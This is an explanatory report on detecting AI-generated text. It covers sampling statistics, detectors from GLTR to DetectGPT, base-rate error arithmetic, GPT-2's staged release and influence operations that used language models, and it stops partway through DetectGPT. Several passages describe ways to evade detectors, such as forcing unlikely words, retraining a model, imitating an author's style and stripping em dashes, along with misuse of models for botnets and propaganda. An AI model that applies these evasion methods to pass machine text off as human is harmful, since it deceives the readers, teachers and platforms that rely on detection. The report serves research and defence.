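# Why Detecting AI-Generated Text Became a Research Priority, and the Fear That AI Would Replace Writers and Artists

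## What AI-text detection is and what people wanted it for

AI-text detection is the task of working out whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The machine is now almost always a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Before ChatGPT, researchers tried to detect machine translations and the nonsense papers generated by SCIgen, a 2005 program whose output sometimes got through peer review. From 2019 on, and especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, schools, journals, publishers and governments wanted detectors because they feared disinformation, cheating, spam and a polluted scientific record. Writers and artists had a related fear that studios and publishers would use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) to replace them or pay them less.

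### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, set out the procedure. The model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a score $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

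$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The way a language model picks each word leaves traces in the text. Suppose only three words could come next, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the model draws at random using these probabilities, it picks the third word one time in ten. Developers usually adjust this, because a long text drawn this way contains too many odd words. One adjustment, temperature, divides the scores by a number before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Another, top-k sampling, keeps only the *k* most likely words, so with *k* = 2 the third word never appears.

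People choose words differently from language models, and the difference shows over enough text. Human writing roughly follows Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one. *Machine Generated Text*, a survey of the field by Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), explains that machine text follows this law less exactly. Machine text also tends to repeat itself. How far it departs from Zipf's law depends on the sampling method, the rule for choosing each word, so a detector built on text from one method does worse on text from another.

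Other differences are stylistic. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) collected comparisons in which model output was more formal and better organised than human writing, with a smaller vocabulary and less emotion. Most of that evidence comes from the ChatGPT of 2023, so it describes the style of one generation of models.

All of these are tendencies, and they are harder to detect in a short text. The business school Chicago Booth reports that three commercial detectors all lost accuracy in a test on passages under 50 words. Human readers are a poor substitute for detectors. In one experiment that Crothers and colleagues review, untrained readers did no better than chance at recognising text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, and a little training raised their accuracy only to 55 percent. Another experiment in their survey found that programs did best on the text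 that fooled people. That makes sense, because excluding unlikely words during sampling makes text read better but also makes its word statistics less like those of human writing.

### The main approaches

Researchers have mostly worked along three lines:

- A trained classifier is a model that has learned from many labelled examples of human and machine text to sort new texts into the two classes.
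- A statistical test uses a language model to measure how probable the words of a text are, on the expectation that machine text scores differently from human text.
- A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its output so that someone who knows the pattern can recognise the output later.

A watermark needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a paper on machine-written peer reviews, notes in its survey of methods that watermarks are therefore of little use when the source model is unknown. Classifiers and statistical tests need only the text.

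Recently a cruder method, asking a general-purpose chatbot, has caught up with them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models the same prompt and the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, identified whether a human or an AI wrote the text with 55 percent accuracy, barely better than chance. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 94 percent.

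### Errors and the base rate

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Any threshold can produce false positives, where the detector labels a human-written text as AI-written, and false negatives, where it labels an AI-written text as human-written. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives.

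Someone who receives a flagged manuscript wants to know how likely it is that a human wrote it. That depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of the texts being checked that are AI-written.

Take a publisher with 10,000 manuscripts, of which 5 percent are AI-written. The detector catches 90 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. There are 500 AI manuscripts, and it flags 450 of them. There are 9,500 human manuscripts, and it flags 95 of those. So 545 writers stand accused and 95 of them, about 17 percent, did nothing wrong, although the detector is right about 99 percent of human writers. In general, with base rate $b$, false-positive rate $f$ and catch rate $t$,

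$$\text{innocent share of flags} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + tb}$$

If the false-positive rate were 0.04 percent, the same publisher would wrongly flag about 4 manuscripts, fewer than 1 in 100 of all those it flagged. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

| Base rate | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged (1% rate) | Innocent share | Human texts flagged (0.04% rate) | Innocent share |
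|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% | 4 | 4% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% | 2 | 0.04% |

When AI text is rare, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate flags more innocent people than guilty ones. If half of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, nearly every flag is correct, but the detector still wrongly flags 50 people who wrote their own work.

The best detectors now wrongly flag well below 1 percent of human-written texts as AI-generated. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector that publishers and researchers use widely, on 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human, and it flagged none. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, flagged one. Both caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram's maker. Finding no errors in 9,687 texts is strong evidence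 of a low error rate, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent. The figure also covers only English.

Detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI-generated text. The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial products on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, or almost 1 in 10. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that free, open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text.

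False negatives are now the larger weakness of the good detectors. All three products in Epoch AI's test caught nearly everything a model had written from a plain prompt. When Epoch AI showed the model five passages by a particular author and asked for an imitation, the products missed between 10 and 18 percent, and around a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing. How much AI text a detector misses depends partly on how many false positives its user will accept. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the paper behind the Chicago brief, proposes that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest rate it will tolerate for one kind of error, and then judge detectors against it. The paper's strict cap is a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, and only Pangram met it without losing accuracy. Even that cap would allow the publisher above 47 false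 accusations.

The base rate is harder to pin down than the error rates, and it changes over time. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged virtually no essays in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. In the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants, although the programme forbade using AI. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detection in mathematical writing, sampled proofs from papers on the repository arXiv and set its detector to a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. By August 2026 the detector flagged 17.6 percent of the proofs. If the false-positive rate held, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those flags were wrong.

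So a 5 percent base rate is already too low for some piles, which makes any single flag more credible than the worked example suggests. Repeated testing has the opposite effect. Each applicant in Isley and colleagues' data submitted five essays. With a 1 percent false-positive rate and independent errors, an applicant who wrote all five unaided would have a nearly 5 percent chance of being flagged at least once. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, which suggests that its actual false-positive rate was much lower than 1 percent.

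### Why researchers built detectors

Crothers and colleagues, who surveyed the field, treated AI-text detection as a security problem and asked who might abuse machine text and how. They sorted the abuses into four groups: malware and social engineering, such as phishing emails written for each victim; influence campaigns, including propaganda and fake product reviews; the exploitation of AI authorship, as in fraudulent papers and student essays; and spam and harassment. Some of this had already happened. One researcher had used GPT-2, which OpenAI partly withheld in 2019 for fear of abuse, to write 55.3 percent of the comments on a federal public comment website, and then withdrew them.

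Fake news was the standard example in early detection research, but Crothers and colleagues thought this emphasis was misplaced. They argued that a propagandist does not need thousands of articles, since one can spread widely and many people read only the headline. They thought the greater danger was masses of machine-written comments that simulate a public consensus.

A year later, Ghosal and colleagues gave much the same list: misinformation and fake news, plagiarism, fake reviews, and contamination of the web. The worry about contamination came partly from AI developers, whose models learn from web text. Wu and colleagues warned that models trained on the output of other models could lose quality and diversity.

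Near the end of their survey Ghosal and colleagues also list the practical situations in which someone would need a detector. There are five:

- misinformation and the moderation of social media, including fake reviews
- academic integrity
- financial services, where the concern is phishing and identity fraud
- customer support, where people may want to know whether they are talking to a machine
- intellectual property

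The list does not include the replacement of writers or other creative workers. The closest item is intellectual property, which covers the unauthorised reproduction of copyrighted books and articles. Crothers and colleagues come about as close when they mention art websites that had banned AI-generated images, but they treat the flood of such images as a threat to the platforms. Wu and colleagues mention safeguarding "artistic expression" in their abstract, and they discuss whether machine text can be copyrighted, but they do not list anyone's job or pay among their reasons for detection.

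This probably reflects how researchers framed the problem more than an oversight. Crothers and colleagues say that the threats they describe typically involve an attacker who tries to pass machine text off as human. An employer who openly replaces a writer with a model is not an attacker in that sense.

The field was small when these motives emerged. Crothers and colleagues knew of only one general survey of detection since the release of GPT-2, but at least four more appeared in 2023 alone. In the best available count, Wu and colleagues searched the main academic databases for work published before November 2023 and kept 83 relevant papers after screening, most of them from 2023. The total depends on their search terms and screening, but the number of papers clearly rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Detection has since become routine enough to have recurring competitions. PAN, a workshop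 series on text forensics, announced in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that it would run its AI-detection contest again and add one on watermarking.

### Deception and loss of work

Two concerns are easy to confuse here because the same technology causes both. One is deception, where a reader, teacher or editor takes machine text for human writing and is worse off for it. The other is loss of work, where a company uses a model for something it would otherwise have paid a person to do.

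Detectors are directly relevant to deception, because the harm depends on someone not knowing where the text came from. But Crothers and colleagues proposed other remedies too. They recommended tests that block automated posting as the first defence against spam, and suggested that employers who distrusted cover letters should rely more on talking to candidates. They also favoured disclosure, in which the maker or supplier of a text states that AI was used in it.

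A detector does much less to protect against loss of work. If a studio announces that a model wrote its script, a detector can only confirm the announcement, and the screenwriter is still out of a job. A rule about what the studio may do or must pay would help the screenwriter.

The concerns overlap in places. Someone who sells machine-written novels under an invented name deceives readers and competes with novelists for their money, and a bookshop that wanted to stop this would need a way to recognise the books. But detectors can also harm writers, who can lose contracts when their work is wrongly flagged as AI-generated. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes how the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on human writing. Some detectors identified every text correctly, while others got every text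 wrong. The Guild warned that even the best detector should never be the sole basis for a decision.

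## A language model withheld in 2019 and the first detectors

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model named GPT-2 and declined to release it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in mostly coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable. Others contained odd errors, such as fires that burned under water.

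OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, and automating spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts. AI researchers at the time normally shared their trained models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It called this decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI also acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the full model. It withheld the model to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

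### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote more coherently, and the months between releases gave the company time to look for misuse before releasing the next one.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported OpenAI's findings and divided possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills or resources, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. They watched online forums where the first two groups gather. They saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code for it, and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. The discussion had declined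 by May. This is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments, which do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought the top tier was the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model.

Outside partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its news stories. OpenAI reported in November that the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. It cited the small difference between the last two scores as one reason for releasing the full model.

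### GLTR

The first widely used detection tool of this period left the verdict to a human reader. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, started from the fact that most text generators stick to likely words more than people do. GLTR makes the difference visible:

1. It gives a language model, such as the small public GPT-2, the text up to a certain word.
2. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next word.
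3. GLTR sorts the vocabulary by probability and finds the rank of the word that actually comes next in the text.
4. It colours that word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple if it ranks lower.
5. It moves on one word and repeats the process.

A passage that is nearly all green and yellow was probably machine-written, while human prose has more red and purple scattered through it. GLTR also graphs the probability of each word and the entropy of each prediction,

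$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability the model gives to word $w$. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Human writers sometimes choose a surprising word even there, which generators rarely do.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 50 articles from each of six sources, three human and three machine. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each of the four colours had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that used word counts. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one.

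For the human test, they recruited 35 students from a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial, and judged five more with them, under a limit of 90 seconds. Each set of five contained two GPT-2 texts, two passages from the *New York Times* and one article by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s program for writing sports and election reports. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 72.3 percent.

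The improvement is large, but the study's design somewhat favoured the tool. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60 percent, more than the students managed unaided. Every student used the colours second, after practice and a tutorial, which may explain some of the gain. The GPT-2 samples were generated at a temperature of 0.7, which makes green words more common. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that someone could evade the overlay by forcing the model to pick unlikely words, but they expected the resulting text to be less coherent and less likely to fool a reader.

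### Grover

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built a fake-news generator, Grover, to study how to detect the articles it wrote. Grover had the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version was the same size, but they trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Each article had labelled fields for the website, date, authors, headline and body. A user could fill in some fields and have Grover write the others. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it would write the article, invent an author and then improve the headline.

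Paid raters scored 100 articles of each kind for trustworthiness on a scale of 1 to 3. Real propaganda articles averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions of them averaged 2.42. Grover's imitations of mainstream news, however, scored lower than the originals.

To turn Grover into a detector, Zellers and colleagues took an earlier snapshot of the model, added a layer that outputs "human" or "machine", and trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. They reported that it classified new articles with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best existing detectors, and concluded that Grover was the best defence against the articles it generated.

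That comparison overstates Grover's advantage. The Grover detector that scored 92 percent had 1.5 billion parameters, while its rivals had at most 355 million. A 355-million-parameter Grover scored 79.5 percent against the largest generator, and the best rival scored about 70. Grover was still the better detector, but more than half of the original gap came from size. The detector also needed many examples of the text it was meant to detect. When it was trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the large generator, its accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than chance. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78 percent.

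Zellers and colleagues had a good explanation for the edge. Grover used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the likeliest words, enough of them to make up a fixed share $p$ of the total probability, and discards the rest. Human writers do not obey that limit. If a human's next word falls inside the allowed set with probability $p$, the chance that a text of $n$ words never leaves the set is

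$$P(\text{no word outside}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.96$, the chance that a human text contains no excluded words is 1.7 percent for 100 words and 0.03 percent for 200. A long text that never uses an excluded word is therefore very probably machine-written. But the excluded words are those to which the generator assigns low probability, and a different model's probabilities differ, so using it to detect their absence is less reliable. Removing the limit does not help a forger much, because the text then drifts further from human language as it gets longer. Detection was hardest with a moderate limit, at $p$ of roughly 0.94 to 0.98.

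### OpenAI's detector

OpenAI tested several ways to detect GPT-2's output. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was 74 percent accurate on text from the full model when the model sampled freely, and 93 percent accurate when the model chose each word from the 40 most likely (top-k sampling). A method that used GPT-2's own probabilities, without further training, was less accurate on the top-k text, at 83 to 85 percent.

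The best detector was a further-trained version of RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it. OpenAI reported about 95 percent accuracy on the full GPT-2, in a test of 5,000 machine-written texts and 5,000 human-written web pages, all 510 tokens long. The most robust version scored between 94 and 96 percent on the full model's text, whichever of three sampling methods produced it. Other versions were much less robust. One trained only on top-k text scored 99 percent on other top-k text but 50 percent, no better than chance, on freely sampled text. Short texts were also harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90 percent only at around 70 words.

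OpenAI judged 95 percent accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent. A detector needs such high accuracy when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 posts on a platform is machine-written and the detector has the same error rate on both kinds of post. At 95 percent accuracy, people would have written 84 percent of the posts it flags. That share falls to 9 percent at 99.9 percent accuracy and to 1 percent at 99.99 percent.

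Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models grew. They thought metadata would remain central to fighting abuse, such as how quickly someone wrote a text, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. They still saw one use for a weak detector. After the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on extremist text, Grover identified only a small percentage of the output, but it almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2 percent of the posts from one network, an investigator has reason to look closer.

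### The case for releasing the model

Many language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described their complaint that the model was only a larger version of an earlier one and that the secrecy was a way to get publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the underlying methods, thought these researchers overlooked how much the demonstration had startled everyone else. But Howard also estimated that anyone could train an equivalent for about $100,000, which a government planning to interfere in an election can easily afford but people who might study the model or build defences often cannot.

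Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, went further in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive, such as Photoshop. In Zhang's view, restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, so they should be publicized. Zhang also argued that GPT-2's samples were too incoherent to misuse and that secrecy would damage a field that depends on researchers checking and extending each other's work.

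The point about quality was the weakest. Zhang later added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer to the showcase stories than the article had first claimed. The researcher who filled a federal comment site with GPT-2 text also showed that the model was good enough for at least one of the abuses people feared. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient, objected to the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

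By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, using about $50,000 of computing time, and published it before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that they wanted to show how easy replication was. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer stop a motivated group from replicating the model.

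Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's developers, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that defenders needed a strong generator to prepare for serious propagandists, who would train something bigger than Grover, which had cost only $35,000. OpenAI's results weaken this argument a little. Its RoBERTa detector beat a GPT-2 detector of the same size, so the best detector need not be the generator. The RoBERTa detector did need samples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had been publishing those since May, without the full model. Defenders still needed the model itself to test what happens when an opponent retrains it. Retraining lowered the accuracy of detectors in both OpenAI's and Middlebury's tests.

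In practice the two camps released their models in similar ways. Zellers's team published the smaller Grover models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Staged release was still recommended afterward, but it depends on the model not leaking. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered limited access in 2022.

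### Influence operations that used language models

The best-documented operations date from 2023 and later, and most used ChatGPT or other commercial models far stronger than GPT-2. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one because its operators didn't check what it posted. ChatGPT often began its refusals with "as an AI language model", and some automated Twitter accounts posted these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. Most of those they checked by hand seemed to belong to real people quoting ChatGPT, but some suspicious ones kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer followed those links to 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet.

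The accounts used stolen selfies, mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and followed and replied to one another. Any two of them were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. These patterns revealed the network, but the AI-text detectors that Yang and Menczer tried could not reliably tell its accounts from human ones. Today's detectors are much better, but they still have trouble with text as short as a tweet.

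The best evidence of the effect on propaganda itself comes from Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*. They studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September, it began publishing AI rewrites of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues had collected nearly everything on the site, so they could compare 22,889 articles from before and after the switch.

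The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. Output had slowed just before the switch to AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect. The range of topics also widened, with more on guns, crime and international news. Other things at the site may have changed at the same time, so AI may not have caused all of these differences.

The articles' persuasiveness did not change measurably after the switch to AI. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets moved readers towards the article's main claim. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers rated the site equally credible in both periods. The result agrees with an earlier laboratory experiment, *How persuasive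 is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The older articles were partisan work by human writers, so AI let the operators produce more material of about the same quality.

Wack and colleagues think the site's operators used the extra rewritten news mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it ran a false story. The site's best-known success was a false story, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. This explanation is consistent with the earlier argument by Crothers and colleagues that a propagandist does not need thousands of false articles, and it adds a reason to produce ordinary articles in bulk.

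The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Its operators had revealed their use of AI by mistakenly leaving the model's notes about its instructions in some articles. One note described the piece as favouring Republicans and Trump, as requested. The researchers also matched the rewritten stories to their originals by their facts, quotations and pictures.

AI companies have another way to study such operations because they can see what their customers type. OpenAI regularly reports on the accounts it bans. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Three of its 2026 reports give more detail on how far the operations reached: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting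 a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August). OpenAI assigned the ratings in the table itself, using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 3 means that an operation reached several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means that it got into mainstream media.

| Operation and report | Main use of ChatGPT | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", February | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on Facebook; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
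| "No Bell", February | Pro-Russian articles for African news sites, many under the name of an apparently invented academic | At most about 3,000 followers per Facebook page; articles on mainstream sites | Low 4 |
| "Fish Food", February | Translations and batches of comments for the Russian network Rybar | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
| Two campaigns from China, June | Comments and images about US data centres, technology and tariffs | Little or no engagement on most posts | 1 |
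| "International Burke Institute", August | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |

In the Fish Food case, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them online under different accounts. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 2,000 times as many views as the least-viewed, from an account with 827. Six tweets is a small sample, but their common origin makes the case close to a natural experiment. An operator without an existing audience gains very little from generated text. Some operators also didn't generate most of their material. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the Burke Institute's website, 34 were copies of existing work.

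OpenAI traced these networks through prompts, exact matches between generated text and public posts, and the locations of the people running Facebook pages. The No Bell investigation began with a tip from Meta. Some operators worried that readers would spot AI text, so they asked for articles without em dashes or removed the dashes afterwards. This did not hide the articles from OpenAI, which had the originals.

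These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught among its own users, and more successful ones might be better at staying hidden. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how dangerous its product looks, and it was a target of the network behind one of the June campaigns. Nor can it see the prompts that operators give to models outside its service. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The user described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

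## ChatGPT, student essays and the rush to build detectors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It could write a passable essay on almost any school subject, and within weeks detecting AI-written work had become an everyday problem for teachers. In the first week of January 2023, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices, citing "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about its accuracy. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it, according to Education Week (2023).

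Schools could request access to ChatGPT despite New York's block, which put it on a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube and Netflix. In May the head of the city's schools changed course. Banks (2023), in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, and promised a toolkit for using it in class. Students could use ChatGPT at home whether or not school networks blocked it, so teachers still had to decide how to judge the essays they received.

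### GPTZero

Edward Tian, a 22-year-old student at Princeton University, spent part of the winter break building a detector called GPTZero and put it online on 2 January 2023. In *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay*, Bowman (2023) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that more than 30,000 people tried GPTZero within a week and that the traffic crashed it.

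The first GPTZero relied on two measures. Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ words, where the model gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Models favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, as GLTR's green words do. The other measure, burstiness, is how much the sentences vary. People tend to mix long and short sentences more than ChatGPT did.

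Tian demonstrated the app on a *New Yorker* story and a ChatGPT-written LinkedIn post, and it told them apart. That was an easy test, and Tian acknowledged that the app made mistakes. The low error rates that researchers now report for GPTZero are for much later versions.

### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023, a language model it had trained further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. The AI texts came from many models, including other companies'. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that on a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector caught 26 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones.

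At these rates, a flag was weak evidence of AI writing where AI use was uncommon. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays and AI wrote 5 percent of them. The classifier flags 130 of the 500 AI essays and 855 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 87 percent of its flags are wrong. If a teacher picked essays at random, 95 percent of the picks would be wrong. Even if AI had written half of the essays, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. The classifier may have done better on ordinary homework, since a challenge set is presumably harder than average, but the announcement included no figures for ordinary homework.

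OpenAI called its classifier "very unreliable" on texts under 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and warned that it could make wrong predictions with extremely high confidence on texts unlike its training data. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told reporters that it "will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI said nobody should use it as the main basis for a decision. The company released it partly to learn whether an imperfect tool was useful, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

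### Turnitin

Turnitin's AI detector reached more students than any other, and many universities already used the company's plagiarism checker. The detector launched on 4 April 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). By 14 May it had checked 38.5 million submissions. In an update that month, Turnitin (2023) said that 9.6 percent of them appeared to contain more than 20 percent AI writing, and 3.5 percent at least 80 percent. Some of the students who submitted this flagged work had their teachers' permission to use AI.

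Teachers' main complaint was false positives, and Turnitin admitted that real-world results differed from its laboratory tests. It ran 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and then made three changes:

- It added an asterisk to scores below 20 percent, where false positives were more common.
- It raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words.
- It changed how it counted the first and last few sentences of a document, which the detector had wrongly flagged more often than the rest.

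Turnitin reported a false-positive rate below 1 percent for documents scoring above 20 percent. Its detector scored about 3.7 million of 38.5 million submissions above that threshold. If the reported rate held in practice, most of those flags were right. Even if people had written all 38.5 million submissions unaided, a 1 percent error rate would have produced only 385,000 of the flags, or about 1 in 10. Still, hundreds of thousands of papers could have been wrongly flagged in under six weeks.

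Turnitin also gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4 percent, which it explained as the share of highlighted sentences that a person had written. The standard false-positive rate is instead the share of human-written sentences that the detector highlights. Turnitin's figure is closer to what a teacher wants to know, but it depends on how much of the submitted text is AI-written. Just over half of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI-written text.

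The percentages were easy to misread. A Turnitin score of 98 percent is an estimate of how much of the document AI wrote, but a teacher could take it for a 98 percent chance that the student cheated. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that other detectors' percentages may be raw model scores or rankings against a reference collection. Even a score meant as a probability depends on the base rate of AI-written text in the developer's calibration data, which may differ greatly from the rate in a particular class.

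By June 2023, a *Washington Post* columnist was hearing from students and parents about accusations of using AI that they said were false. These disputes are hard to settle. A plagiarism report can point to the copied source, which the student and teacher can check, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that an AI detector provides only a label and a score.

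### DetectGPT

While companies were releasing products, researchers at Stanford University found a better way to detect generated text using a model's probabilities. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures how slightly rewriting a passage changes its probability under the model. A model tends to generate words with high probability, so its output is usually near a peak, where most small changes make the passage less likely. People don't choose words according to the model's probabilities, so changing a few of their words may make the passage more or less likely.

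DetectGPT tests for this in five steps:

1. It has the suspected model compute the log probability of the passage, $\log p(x)$, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its words.
2. A second model, T5, rewrites the passage slightly. In the main test, the program blanked out random two-word stretches until 15 percent of the words were gone, and T5 filled the gaps.
3. It repeats the rewriting, 100 times in that test, to get versions $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$.
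4. The suspected model computes the log probability of every version, and DetectGPT takes the average.
5. It subtracts that average from the original's log probability and flags the passage if the drop is large.

The drop is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

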